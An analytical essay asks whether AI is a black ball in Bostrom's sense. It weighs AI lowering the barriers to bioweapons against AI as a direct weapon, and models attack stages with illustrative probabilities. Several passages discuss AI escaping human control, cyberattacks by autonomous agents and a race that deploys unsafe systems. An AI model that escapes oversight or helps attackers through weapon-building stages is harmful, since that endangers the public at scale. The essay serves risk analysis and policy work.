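# Does AI make other weapons easier to use, or is it an easy weapon itself?

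## What is a black ball, and when is destruction easy enough to count as one?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a "black ball" as a technology that devastates civilization by default, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they have ever been. The hypothesis is that people will eventually invent one if they keep inventing. Artificial intelligence could be a black ball in two ways. It might make other weapons, such as engineered pathogens, much easier to build and use, or it might itself be a weapon that many people could use.

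### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technique, and he uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as machines. White balls are beneficial, and gray balls are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, various gray ones and so far no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. The nearest historical cases are the techniques that let Europeans extend their power across the oceans. They were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but the civilization that invented them survived.

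Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a gray ball. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, nothing about the idea guaranteed that a bomb would be hard to make. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so difficult and expensive to produce that, seventy-three years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no group outside a government had ever had one.

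Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard would spread the secret by explaining the danger to colleagues, but they could discover it themselves if he kept quiet. Even if he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the physicists who lose their jobs speculate about the reason, some of them work it out, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. Soon any inventive science student can do the same. The government might try to confiscate the materials instead, but glass and metal are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what happens begin to blow up cities. In the better ending, the survivors live under constant surveillance, without glass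 or electricity. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb, though a later civilization could still use the knowledge.

The explosion is equally powerful in the real history and the imagined one, but it is easier to produce in the imagined one. That difference alone makes the technology a black ball instead of a gray one.

The urn is a crude metaphor. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that technology does not arrive at random, because engineers develop each new technique by explicable steps from neighboring ones. Bostrom had already refined the metaphor by adding balls whose texture hints at their color and strings that pull out other balls along with the one drawn. Ćirković wants researchers to map the "tech tree" in advance so that they can find the black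 balls and, presumably, leave them in the urn. He places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a full map is impossible. But even a good map would have gaps, and it would give no protection against a black ball it omitted.

### The hypothesis and its conditions

Bostrom's precise claim is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present world order, and it has three features:

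1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even ones that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
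3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort. A few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen percent of today's roughly eight billion people is about 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and the world economy recovered most of that within a few years. Bostrom calls even the attacks of September 11, 2001 "insignificantly small-scale" by these standards.

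The bar is high, but well below human extinction, because Bostrom wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or a world government. A catastrophe far short of extinction could do that. He also defines a stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerns extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization isn't necessarily doomed. A vulnerability begins when somebody discovers a dangerous technique, and it ends if an affordable defense appears. Better policing or global governance could also stabilize the world while the vulnerability lasts. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Bostrom and van der Merwe take the same position in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a version for general readers.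 Neither text estimates how many black balls there are.

### The trade-off between ease and harm

"Easy nukes" is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, or in plainer words an easy-destruction technology. It is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other inside this definition. The more harm a single use does, the less easy that use needs to be. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore exists when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, and also when extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. Three of Bostrom's scenarios mark out the range:

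| Scenario | What it takes | What one success yields | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone, in one afternoon at the kitchen sink | A portable thermonuclear bomb | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | One bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | A biological agent that kills billions from a single release | Yes |

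"Moderate" harm here includes the loss of a whole city. Even if nuclear weapons were very easy to make, no single person could devastate civilization, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people could each destroy one city without coordinating or even knowing of one another. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual of people whom no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

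If the bomb instead takes five people a year, far fewer attempts will succeed, and each success will produce one small weapon. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might then escape destruction, though a well-resourced terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. His examples are al-Qaeda in 2001 and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. He writes that moderately easy nukes "might not quite rise" to the level of a civilizational vulnerability.

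The "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario involves the same team working for the same year, but on a different weapon. One success anywhere would be enough to bring down civilization, which Bostrom expects would probably happen within a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Two technologies can take the same effort to use and only one be a black ball, because the harm from each success differs. If *n* groups try independently and each has a chance *q* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With twenty groups and a one-in-ten chance each, figures chosen only for illustration, that is about 88 percent. If success means a pathogen that kills billions, civilization is very likely lost. If it means a bomb of a few kilotons, the expected result is two cities hit, which is horrifying but far short of killing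 15 percent of humanity. Ease still matters a great deal in the pathogen case, since lowering each group's chance to one in a hundred cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 18 percent.

One might hope to change people's motives instead. Ćirković stresses that membership in the apocalyptic residual can change. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of it, so resisting them would shrink it. He calls this radicalization the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The example is fictional, so it can't show how common the effect is, but it is hard to dispute that experience helps turn people into would-be destroyers.

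Bostrom doubts that a smaller residual would help much. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Nobody knows in advance how much worse it is, and he treats a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. The number of willing users needed to devastate civilization is then uncertain by about four factors of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A halving covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so it removes roughly 0.3 ÷ 4, or 8 percent, of the risk. Bostrom's rough figure is 5 or 10 percent.

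The same arithmetic holds for halving the number of people who are able to use the technology. But that number can change far more than human motives plausibly could, because a technology can become easier to use after it is invented. A technique that a few hundred specialists can perform may, after some years of refinement, come within reach of hundreds of millions of people. Bostrom allows that a black-ball technology might at first need special equipment and training in a particular kind of laboratory, and that closer screening of laboratory staff could noticeably reduce the danger during that period.

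### Other kinds of black ball, and where Bostrom puts AI

Destruction can also become likely without becoming easy. In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. A nuclear power that could completely disarm its rival by attacking first would be in that position, and mutual fear could push both sides toward war. In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging action, and the damage adds up to devastation. In a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of discovering it. An example would be a physics experiment that unexpectedly began converting the planet into an exotic form of matter.

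The Type-2 cases require only ordinary self-interest or fear, whereas "easy nukes" require someone with very unusual values, who would blow up a city even though he would suffer greatly for it. Type-1 danger therefore arises when the ability spreads so widely that some such person has it.

Bostrom classifies AI, as a possible black ball, under Type-2a. He lists it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and vast swarms of killer drones as technologies that might create "safe first strike" situations, in which states face strong incentives to use a technology destructively although all of them would be better off if none did. His note 29 describes a race to build machine superintelligence, in which competition could force the leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to a rival who will take greater risks. Bostrom counts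 this race as Type-2a, even though nobody in it wants a disaster, because the developers' strategic situation gives them reason to impose the risk on everyone else. He reserves Type-0 for plain bad luck, where the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well.

Neither passage classifies AI as a Type-1 technology. Bostrom's real-world concern in that category is biotechnology, including DNA synthesis machines and amateur "biohacking". He discusses AI as a defense against Type-1 threats. In a scenario called the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software checks the recordings for signs that someone is preparing an act of mass destruction.

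Bostrom's emphasis has since shifted. In August 2024 the podcast host Spencer Greenberg asked him how likely humanity is to draw a black ball. He gave no probability, but guessed that a black ball would most probably come from something that intermediate levels of AI make possible before superintelligence arrives, such as a tool for designing bioweapons (The Cognitive Revolution, *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*). He also mentioned AI surveillance and automated propaganda that could disrupt how society works. He was answering briefly in a rapid-fire round and gave no argument. In a February 2026 interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he judged that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. He named the human misuse of AI to create weapons of mass destruction as a separate risk from a breakthrough system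 with the wrong goals. A bioweapon design tool might still be a Type-2a problem if only a few governments had it, but could bring about the biological version of "easy nukes" if millions of people did.

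## What are the two readings of AI, and how can they be told apart?

In that last example, the pathogen does the killing, and AI makes it easier to design. An AI system that picked out human targets and attacked them with armed drones would be much closer to a weapon itself. The two readings are separate, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

### The two claims

On the threshold-lowering reading, AI is dangerous because it reduces the skill, cost or time needed to use other destructive technologies. A virus, nerve agent or bomb does the destroying, while AI provides something the would-be user lacks, usually expertise. The danger comes from people who already want to kill on a huge scale but can't yet do it. If pathogens and bombs were just as hard to make with AI as without it, this reading would be false, however capable AI became.

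On the direct-weapon reading, AI is itself the destructive technology, and many actors could use it. The AI system causes the harm directly, for instance by disabling the computers that run a country's power grid. The dangerous actors are all those able to obtain and run such a system and willing to use it against other people. The claim therefore requires both great destructive power and wide access. A devastating AI system that only one government possessed would be a grave problem, but it would fall outside this reading because access would not be wide.

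The consulting firm Gladstone AI used a similar pair of terms in a 2024 report for the US State Department. It warned of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks, where WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction, as VentureBeat reported in *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. But according to TIME, the firm divided the risks in its report into "weaponization risk" and "loss of control", and the weaponization category covered AI that could "design and even execute" catastrophic attacks. Designing a pathogen belongs to the threshold-lowering reading, while executing a cyberattack is closer to the direct-weapon reading. Gladstone's categories depend on who controls the AI, not on whether the AI or another weapon does the damage.

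### Where the readings come from

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, combined elements of both readings in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He compared twentieth-century weapons with three twenty-first-century technologies: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to be large. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

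That is most of the threshold-lowering reading, except that Joy expected companies seeking profit, rather than AI, to develop and spread the knowledge. His essay discusses AI under robotics, as one of the possible destroyers. Joy thought computers might match human intelligence by about 2030, and that intelligent robots could then make improved copies of themselves and replace humanity. Self-replication worried him most about all three technologies, because robots and microbes, unlike bombs, can multiply.

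Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy at length and applies the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on his website in January 2026. He writes that advances in molecular biology have made the materials for biological weapons much easier to get, but that making such a weapon still takes enormous expertise. By that account, Joy was right about the materials but too pessimistic about how quickly the knowledge would spread. Amodei fears that AI will now spread that knowledge.

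Amodei starts by assuming that AI systems do what their users want, which sets aside the danger of AI acting on its own. Mass killing then requires both motive and ability, and he suspects that the two rarely go together. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and patience. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs for 17 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Neither used a contagious agent. Amodei argues that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving the loner the skills of a virologist.

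Suppose Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is 8,000 people and one person in 100,000 can make a devastating weapon. If ability and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 8,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.08, so there would probably be nobody. If able people are less murderous than average, the number would be lower still. If AI then extended the ability to one person in a hundred, including one in a hundred of the residual, the expected number would rise to 80, even though nobody had become more violent. The figures for ability are invented, but the overlap grows in this way whatever the starting point.

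Amodei thinks the best objection is that many violent people may not want to use a biological weapon even if they can. The work could take months, and the disease might infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular victims. He would bet on a delay between attacks becoming possible and actually happening. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and committed terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, spend a long time preparing.

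Amodei had earlier been one of 26 co-authors of a report that divided the dangers of AI misuse differently. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would both "expand existing threats" and "introduce new threats". Existing threats expand because a trained system can do a task more cheaply than a person, and because software is easy to copy and spreads fast. More people can then carry out a familiar attack, more often and against more targets. The report's main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal researches a victim and writes a personal message to trick them. With AI, the criminal might not need to speak the victim's language.

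New threats arise when AI does something people can't, or when attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems. The first part of this division is close to the threshold-lowering reading, but a new threat need not be a weapon. Software that imitates a person's voice makes new kinds of fraud possible, but it won't devastate civilization. A self-driving car that crashes because someone altered a stop sign is the target of the attack. The report also covers only deliberate misuse, with technology that seemed plausible within five years, so it excludes an AI that escapes everyone's control.

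Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may also make people more willing to attack, because they can stay anonymous and need not see their victims. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon, for example, does not have to be at the scene. Neither reading captures this effect well, and if it is large, AI changes people's motives as well as their abilities.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes the best-known case against calling AI a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Engineers design missiles and bullets to damage a target, whereas AI has uses as varied as shopping, farming and stock trading. It can become part of a weapon, as an engine becomes part of a tank, so he calls it "the ultimate enabler".

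This seems accurate as a description of AI in general. It is a weaker argument against the direct-weapon reading, because a technology with many peaceful uses can still serve as a weapon. The September 11 hijackers, for example, used passenger aircraft as weapons. Unlike an engine, an AI agent can also choose its own route to a goal, since it is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools and little human direction. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems built for a single task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and deliberately left more general AI aside.

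*The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, makes a similar case about more advanced systems. It questions the comparison between human-level AI and a nuclear-style "wonder weapon", arguing that such an AI would transform international security mainly through information. But the essay also accepts that AI could spread recipes for weapons of mass destruction and that cyberattacks can damage critical infrastructure, which means an attack made entirely of information can cut off a city's electricity.

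### Three tests

The removal test is to imagine a world without the other destructive technology and see whether the harm remains. A chatbot's advice on growing dangerous pathogens would hurt nobody if no such pathogens existed, but an AI agent could still shut down a power grid in a world without pathogens, bombs or poisons. The test works best if we remove only the specialized means of destruction and leave ordinary things such as computers, factories and power stations, because no AI can do harm if it has nothing to act on.

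The bottleneck test is to list what an attacker who has the AI still lacks. Zarka (2026) notes in *Revolution or Evolution*, a guide for diplomats, that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally depended on materials and equipment, specialized facilities and human expertise. A chatbot can supply only the expertise, and perhaps not all of it, because some is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. AI is one ingredient among several if the attacker still needs a laboratory, but it is much more like a weapon if they need only the AI and some ordinary computers.

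The answer can change over time. Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. But in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he added that progress in related fields is making such weapons easier to build, and that AI agents may do some of the work themselves.

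The substitution test is to imagine a skilled, unscrupulous person in place of the AI. If that person could do the same job, then AI contributes by making such help cheap and available. An experienced virologist could coach an amateur through an experiment, but there are few virologists and hardly any would agree to do it. Brundage and colleagues call AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is, because both can serve good or bad ends.

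If no human could do the job, AI adds a new kind of attack. The same report gives the example of a drone swarm, where no team of people could realistically choose every drone's flight path. It also mentions Stuxnet, the software that disrupted Iran's nuclear program from inside computers with no outside connection, where nobody could send it commands. But Stuxnet was conventional software, so a job that humans can't do doesn't always require AI.

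The substitution test is harder to apply when AI can do the work of many people at once. Mitre asks what the US government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A person could replace any one of them, but no attacker could hire a million such people.

Only the removal test directly concerns what does the destroying. The bottleneck test shows how much else an attack requires, and the substitution test shows whether AI adds a new ability or supplies an existing one more cheaply. The three tests can therefore give conflicting results, and a case where they do lies somewhere between the two readings.

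### Five cases

| Case | Removal: does the harm remain without another weapon? | Bottleneck: what does the attacker still need? | Substitution: could a skilled human do the job? | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that advises on a pathogen | No | Laboratory, materials, practical skill | Yes | Threshold-lowering |
| Agent that breaks into networks | Yes | Targets with weak defenses | One break-in, yes; thousands at once, no | Mostly direct-weapon |
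| Armed autonomous drone | No, the drone needs its explosive | Drones and explosives | One drone, yes; a large swarm, no | Between the two |
| AI that nobody controls | Depends on how it does harm | There is no attacker | Does not apply | Direct-weapon, but with no user |
| AI that invents a new weapon | No | The means to build the weapon | Perhaps, but more slowly | Threshold-lowering, with a new technology |

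The chatbot is the clearest case because all three tests give the same result. Sandbrink (2023) reached a similar view in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, which distinguishes language models from biological design tools, the specialized AI systems that help scientists design proteins and organisms. He expected language models in particular to lower the barriers to misuse, because they can give non-experts information and help them with laboratory work.

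The network agent counts as a direct weapon under the removal test, because it can do damage using only ordinary computers. But human hackers already do the same job, so a single agent also resembles a cheap hired expert. Mitre puts cyberattacks under both headings, warning that AI could be a "malicious mentor" that teaches non-experts to write harmful software and, separately, a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's ability to strike back. Being a weapon doesn't make the agent a black ball. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, but considers them much less likely than biological attacks to kill people.

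With the drone, the explosive kills and the AI selects the victim, so it would be odd to call the AI either a mere aid to the explosive or the whole weapon. AI replaces the pilot of a single drone, but it can also fly thousands together, which no group of pilots could do, although the attacker still has to buy and arm them. Cheap hardware can also make attacks easier without any AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that inexpensive hobby drones had already allowed the Islamic State to attack from the air.

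An AI that nobody controls causes the destruction itself, but nobody is using it as a weapon. This could happen without the apocalyptic residual, since a well-meaning developer could lose control by mistake. If someone released such a system on purpose, knowing what it would do, the case would fully fit the direct-weapon reading.

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks people focus too much on control. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not a "rogue" system escapes. Nielsen thinks many people find a rogue system implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole danger. His argument is strong if the AI would need an engineered virus to do its damage, because a human with the same AI could make the virus too. It is weaker if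 AI systems already run the robots, power stations and supply chains that people depend on. Those systems could then cut people off from food and electricity without any new weapon, and the loss of control would be the main problem.

The AI inventor case differs from the chatbot case because the weapon does not exist yet. Amodei's example is "mirror life". The molecules in every living thing share a particular handedness, and organisms built from their mirror images might be indigestible to every enzyme on Earth. In the worst case, they could spread without limit and crowd out all other life. In a 2024 letter, a group of scientists warned against creating them. According to the accompanying report, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks that an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 might find a way to make them much sooner, and help somebody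 do it. Both the timing and the effects are highly uncertain.

Existing models are a long way from that, but they do more than repeat published knowledge. Biological models can already generate new proteins, genes and longer stretches of genetic code, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Sandbrink warned that combining such design tools with language models could increase the maximum harm a biological agent can do and make such agents widely available. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, an AI that invents weapons is like a ball with a string attached that pulls out another ball. Deleting a chatbot would deprive an amateur of its help, but deleting an AI that had invented a weapon would change little once somebody had published the design.

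### One model, two readings

The readings describe ways AI leads to harm, and several of them can apply to a single model. The same system can answer questions about a virus in one conversation and break into a network in the next. In this respect AI differs from older sources of catastrophic risk, which the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) describes as specific technologies held by relatively few actors.

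Amodei's proposals for regulation reflect this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for outside experts to test each of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Biological weapons belong to the threshold-lowering reading and loss of control to the direct-weapon reading, while cyberattacks fit both. He compared current AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He suggested that later systems might be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". That comparison also falls between the readings, because plutonium is the hardest part of a bomb to get but is not itself a bomb.

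The boundary can also move as AI takes over more of the work. A chatbot that explains an experiment leaves most of the labor to the attacker, while an AI agent that ordered the supplies and ran an automated laboratory would leave very little. The removal test would give the same result in both cases, because the pathogen would still do the killing. But if a person could cause an epidemic by typing a request, the threshold would have fallen so far that the AI would be the weapon for that person.

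## How could one general model lower the barriers to many weapons?

An attack with a pathogen, a nerve agent or a nuclear bomb has several stages, and it fails if the attacker fails at any one of them. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) lists five stages for a biological attack: conceiving a plan, acquiring what it needs, producing enough of the pathogen or toxin, turning it into a weapon, and delivering it. Other weapons also require knowledge, materials, hands-on work and delivery. A chatbot supplies mainly knowledge, so it helps far more with some stages than with others, and nobody can yet cause an epidemic with a chatbot alone.

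### A rich group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, also spent years trying to make biological weapons. According to a 1999 history, *Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect had a toxin laboratory by 1990 and later replaced it with two new ones. In April 1990 members tried to release botulinum toxin from a vehicle near the Japanese parliament. In 1993 the sect's leader took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire, hoping to bring back the Ebola virus. That year the sect also tried to spread anthrax from its Tokyo office building, which caused foul smells and killed some pets. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts by Aum Shinrikyo to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, despite the sect's "considerable wealth and scientific expertise".

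Much of that expertise was the wrong kind. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had a doctorate in virology, but anthrax and botulinum toxin come from bacteria. Sandbrink reports a hypothesis that Endo did not understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it makes. Endo also failed to turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one, although he had written instructions for doing so.

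Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the main study of these failures, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). His team interviewed key members of the sect, some of them on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying when CNAS presented the study, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He thought a trained chemist could come closer to following a recipe, which would explain why the sect did better with nerve gas. But chemistry probably takes some hands-on skill too, even if it takes less. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites scholars who find tacit knowledge in every science, and one who finds it even in using a bread machine that comes with a manual.

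Sandbrink thinks a chatbot might have helped Endo. When he asked ChatGPT in June 2023, its answer covered the point that Endo had apparently missed. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can also raise a problem that the user did not know to ask about. But Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge, and advice does little for muscle memory, such as the feel of handling a pipette. It could do much more for tricks that could be written down but haven't been, and for problems that draw on several specialties. Aum also failed for other reasons, so nobody can tell whether better advice would have been enough.

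### What help at one stage is worth

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate this calculation.

| Case | Knowledge | Materials | Hands-on work | Delivery | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
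| Good advice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Perfect advice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Good advice and better hands-on work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| A little help with everything | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

Good advice makes the attack four times as likely to succeed, and perfect advice five times. Help at a stage with success probability *p* can multiply the whole attack's chance of success by at most 1/*p*, which for knowledge is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Once the advice is good, further gains depend more on laboratory work. Doubling the chance of success in hands-on work, from 0.1 to 0.2, then raises the attack's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.04, eight times the original figure.

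The last row of the table shows that an AI that improved the odds at every stage by half would raise the overall chance as much as perfect advice does, even though it would be unimpressive in any single test.

Walsh tried the same multiplication with data from an experiment by OpenAI. A hundred people wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched the five stages. Half used a chatbot and the internet, and half used only the internet. Experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, ran 10,000 simulations, and got an average chance of completing all five stages of 0.5 percent without the chatbot and 1.7 percent with it. An average gain of about 28 percent per stage is enough to produce that difference. But OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the simulation may have only compounded random variation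 in the scores. Walsh also acknowledges that getting from a good written plan to a working weapon takes much more work.

The stages of a real attack also affect one another. An attacker who chooses a more harmful pathogen may find it harder to obtain, and health authorities may respond more strongly to the more severe disease. Walsh warns that a chain model can oversimplify by leaving out these interactions, and that some attacks skip stages.

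### Who becomes dangerous

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modeled a biological attack as a chain of steps to estimate who is most likely to carry one out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes the steps as a harmful intention, an idea, genetic data, a live organism, testing and release. Sandberg and Nelson assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. They concluded that if an attack did happen, a powerful actor would probably be behind it. In their model, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source when there are fewer steps.

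Suppose, as a simplification, that a strong group has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, a weak group has a 30 percent chance, and 1,000 weak groups try for each strong one. The strong group is three times as likely as a weak group to succeed at each step, so over ten steps it is 3^10, or about 59,000, times as likely to succeed at all of them. A successful attack is then about 59 times as likely to come from the strong group as from all the weak ones together. If the attack takes only three steps, the strong group is just 27 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, and a successful attack is about 37 times as likely to come from the weak groups.

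AI could therefore matter most by reducing the number of separate steps needed to develop a weapon. Walsh wrote in 2024 that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step. Sandbrink expected that later systems might plan experiments and direct laboratory robots, which would combine several steps and reduce the need for people with hands-on laboratory skills. He also noted that secret weapons programs in Iraq and the Soviet Union had struggled to coordinate large teams, a difficulty that a small group with capable AI agents might avoid.

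The S-shaped curve also suggests that people with some training should gain the most from advice, because experts near the top have little left to gain and complete novices may stay near the bottom even with help. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a similar assumption about a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work. The AI would raise the share of people who could make a virus from 20 to 40 percent among about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, and from 1 to 11 percent among about 20 million science and engineering graduates. That would add 30,000 capable people from the first group and two million from the second. Almost none of them would want to use the ability, and the percentages are judgments about a hypothetical system.

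Nelson has since argued, in an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that AI companies focus too much on the "lone wolf" and neglect states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes the article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. This argument fits the 2020 model, in which an organized group with laboratories and staff remains the likelier attacker while the chain is long.

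Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) claims that for newly engineered pathogens, this step is testing how far they spread. He argues that spread depends mostly on the people or animals a pathogen infects and how they behave, so nobody can calculate it from the pathogen's design alone. He judges this testing to be tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and thinks AI would not make it easier because what is missing is real-world data. On this view, only a well-resourced group that intends harm could develop such a weapon.

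If Montague is right, AI advice on the easier steps would hardly change the overall chance. He presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says blame mainly amateurs, but they concluded nearly the reverse. He bases his ratio on reasoning about ecosystems, not on measurements. The argument also applies much less to known pathogens, which have already spread in nature. For those, he relies on health authorities, who would recognize the disease and might already have a vaccine.

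So far "success" has meant the same amount of harm for everyone, but Sandbrink's distinction between language models and biological design tools allows the amount to differ. Language models could let more people cause as much harm as experts already can, while design tools could let experts cause more. In Bostrom's terms, a language model mainly raises the number of groups that try and each group's chance of success, and a design tool raises the damage from each success. The number of attempts might grow even if a model's advice were poor, because people who believe AI has made the work manageable are more likely to try.

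In 2023, design tools could produce only fairly simple proteins, and Sandbrink called most of the risks speculative. Such tools have since multiplied. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The count includes tools for ordinary research, so it measures the technology's spread better than its danger.

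### From one developer to everyone

A capability that only one company has can't help many attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that capabilities spread to other people because cheaper chips and better training methods reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

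Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance each year, and a "performance effect", in which the same budget buys a better model each year. A dangerous capability would therefore usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, then reach smaller firms and eventually individuals. By then, the leading companies would have stronger models.

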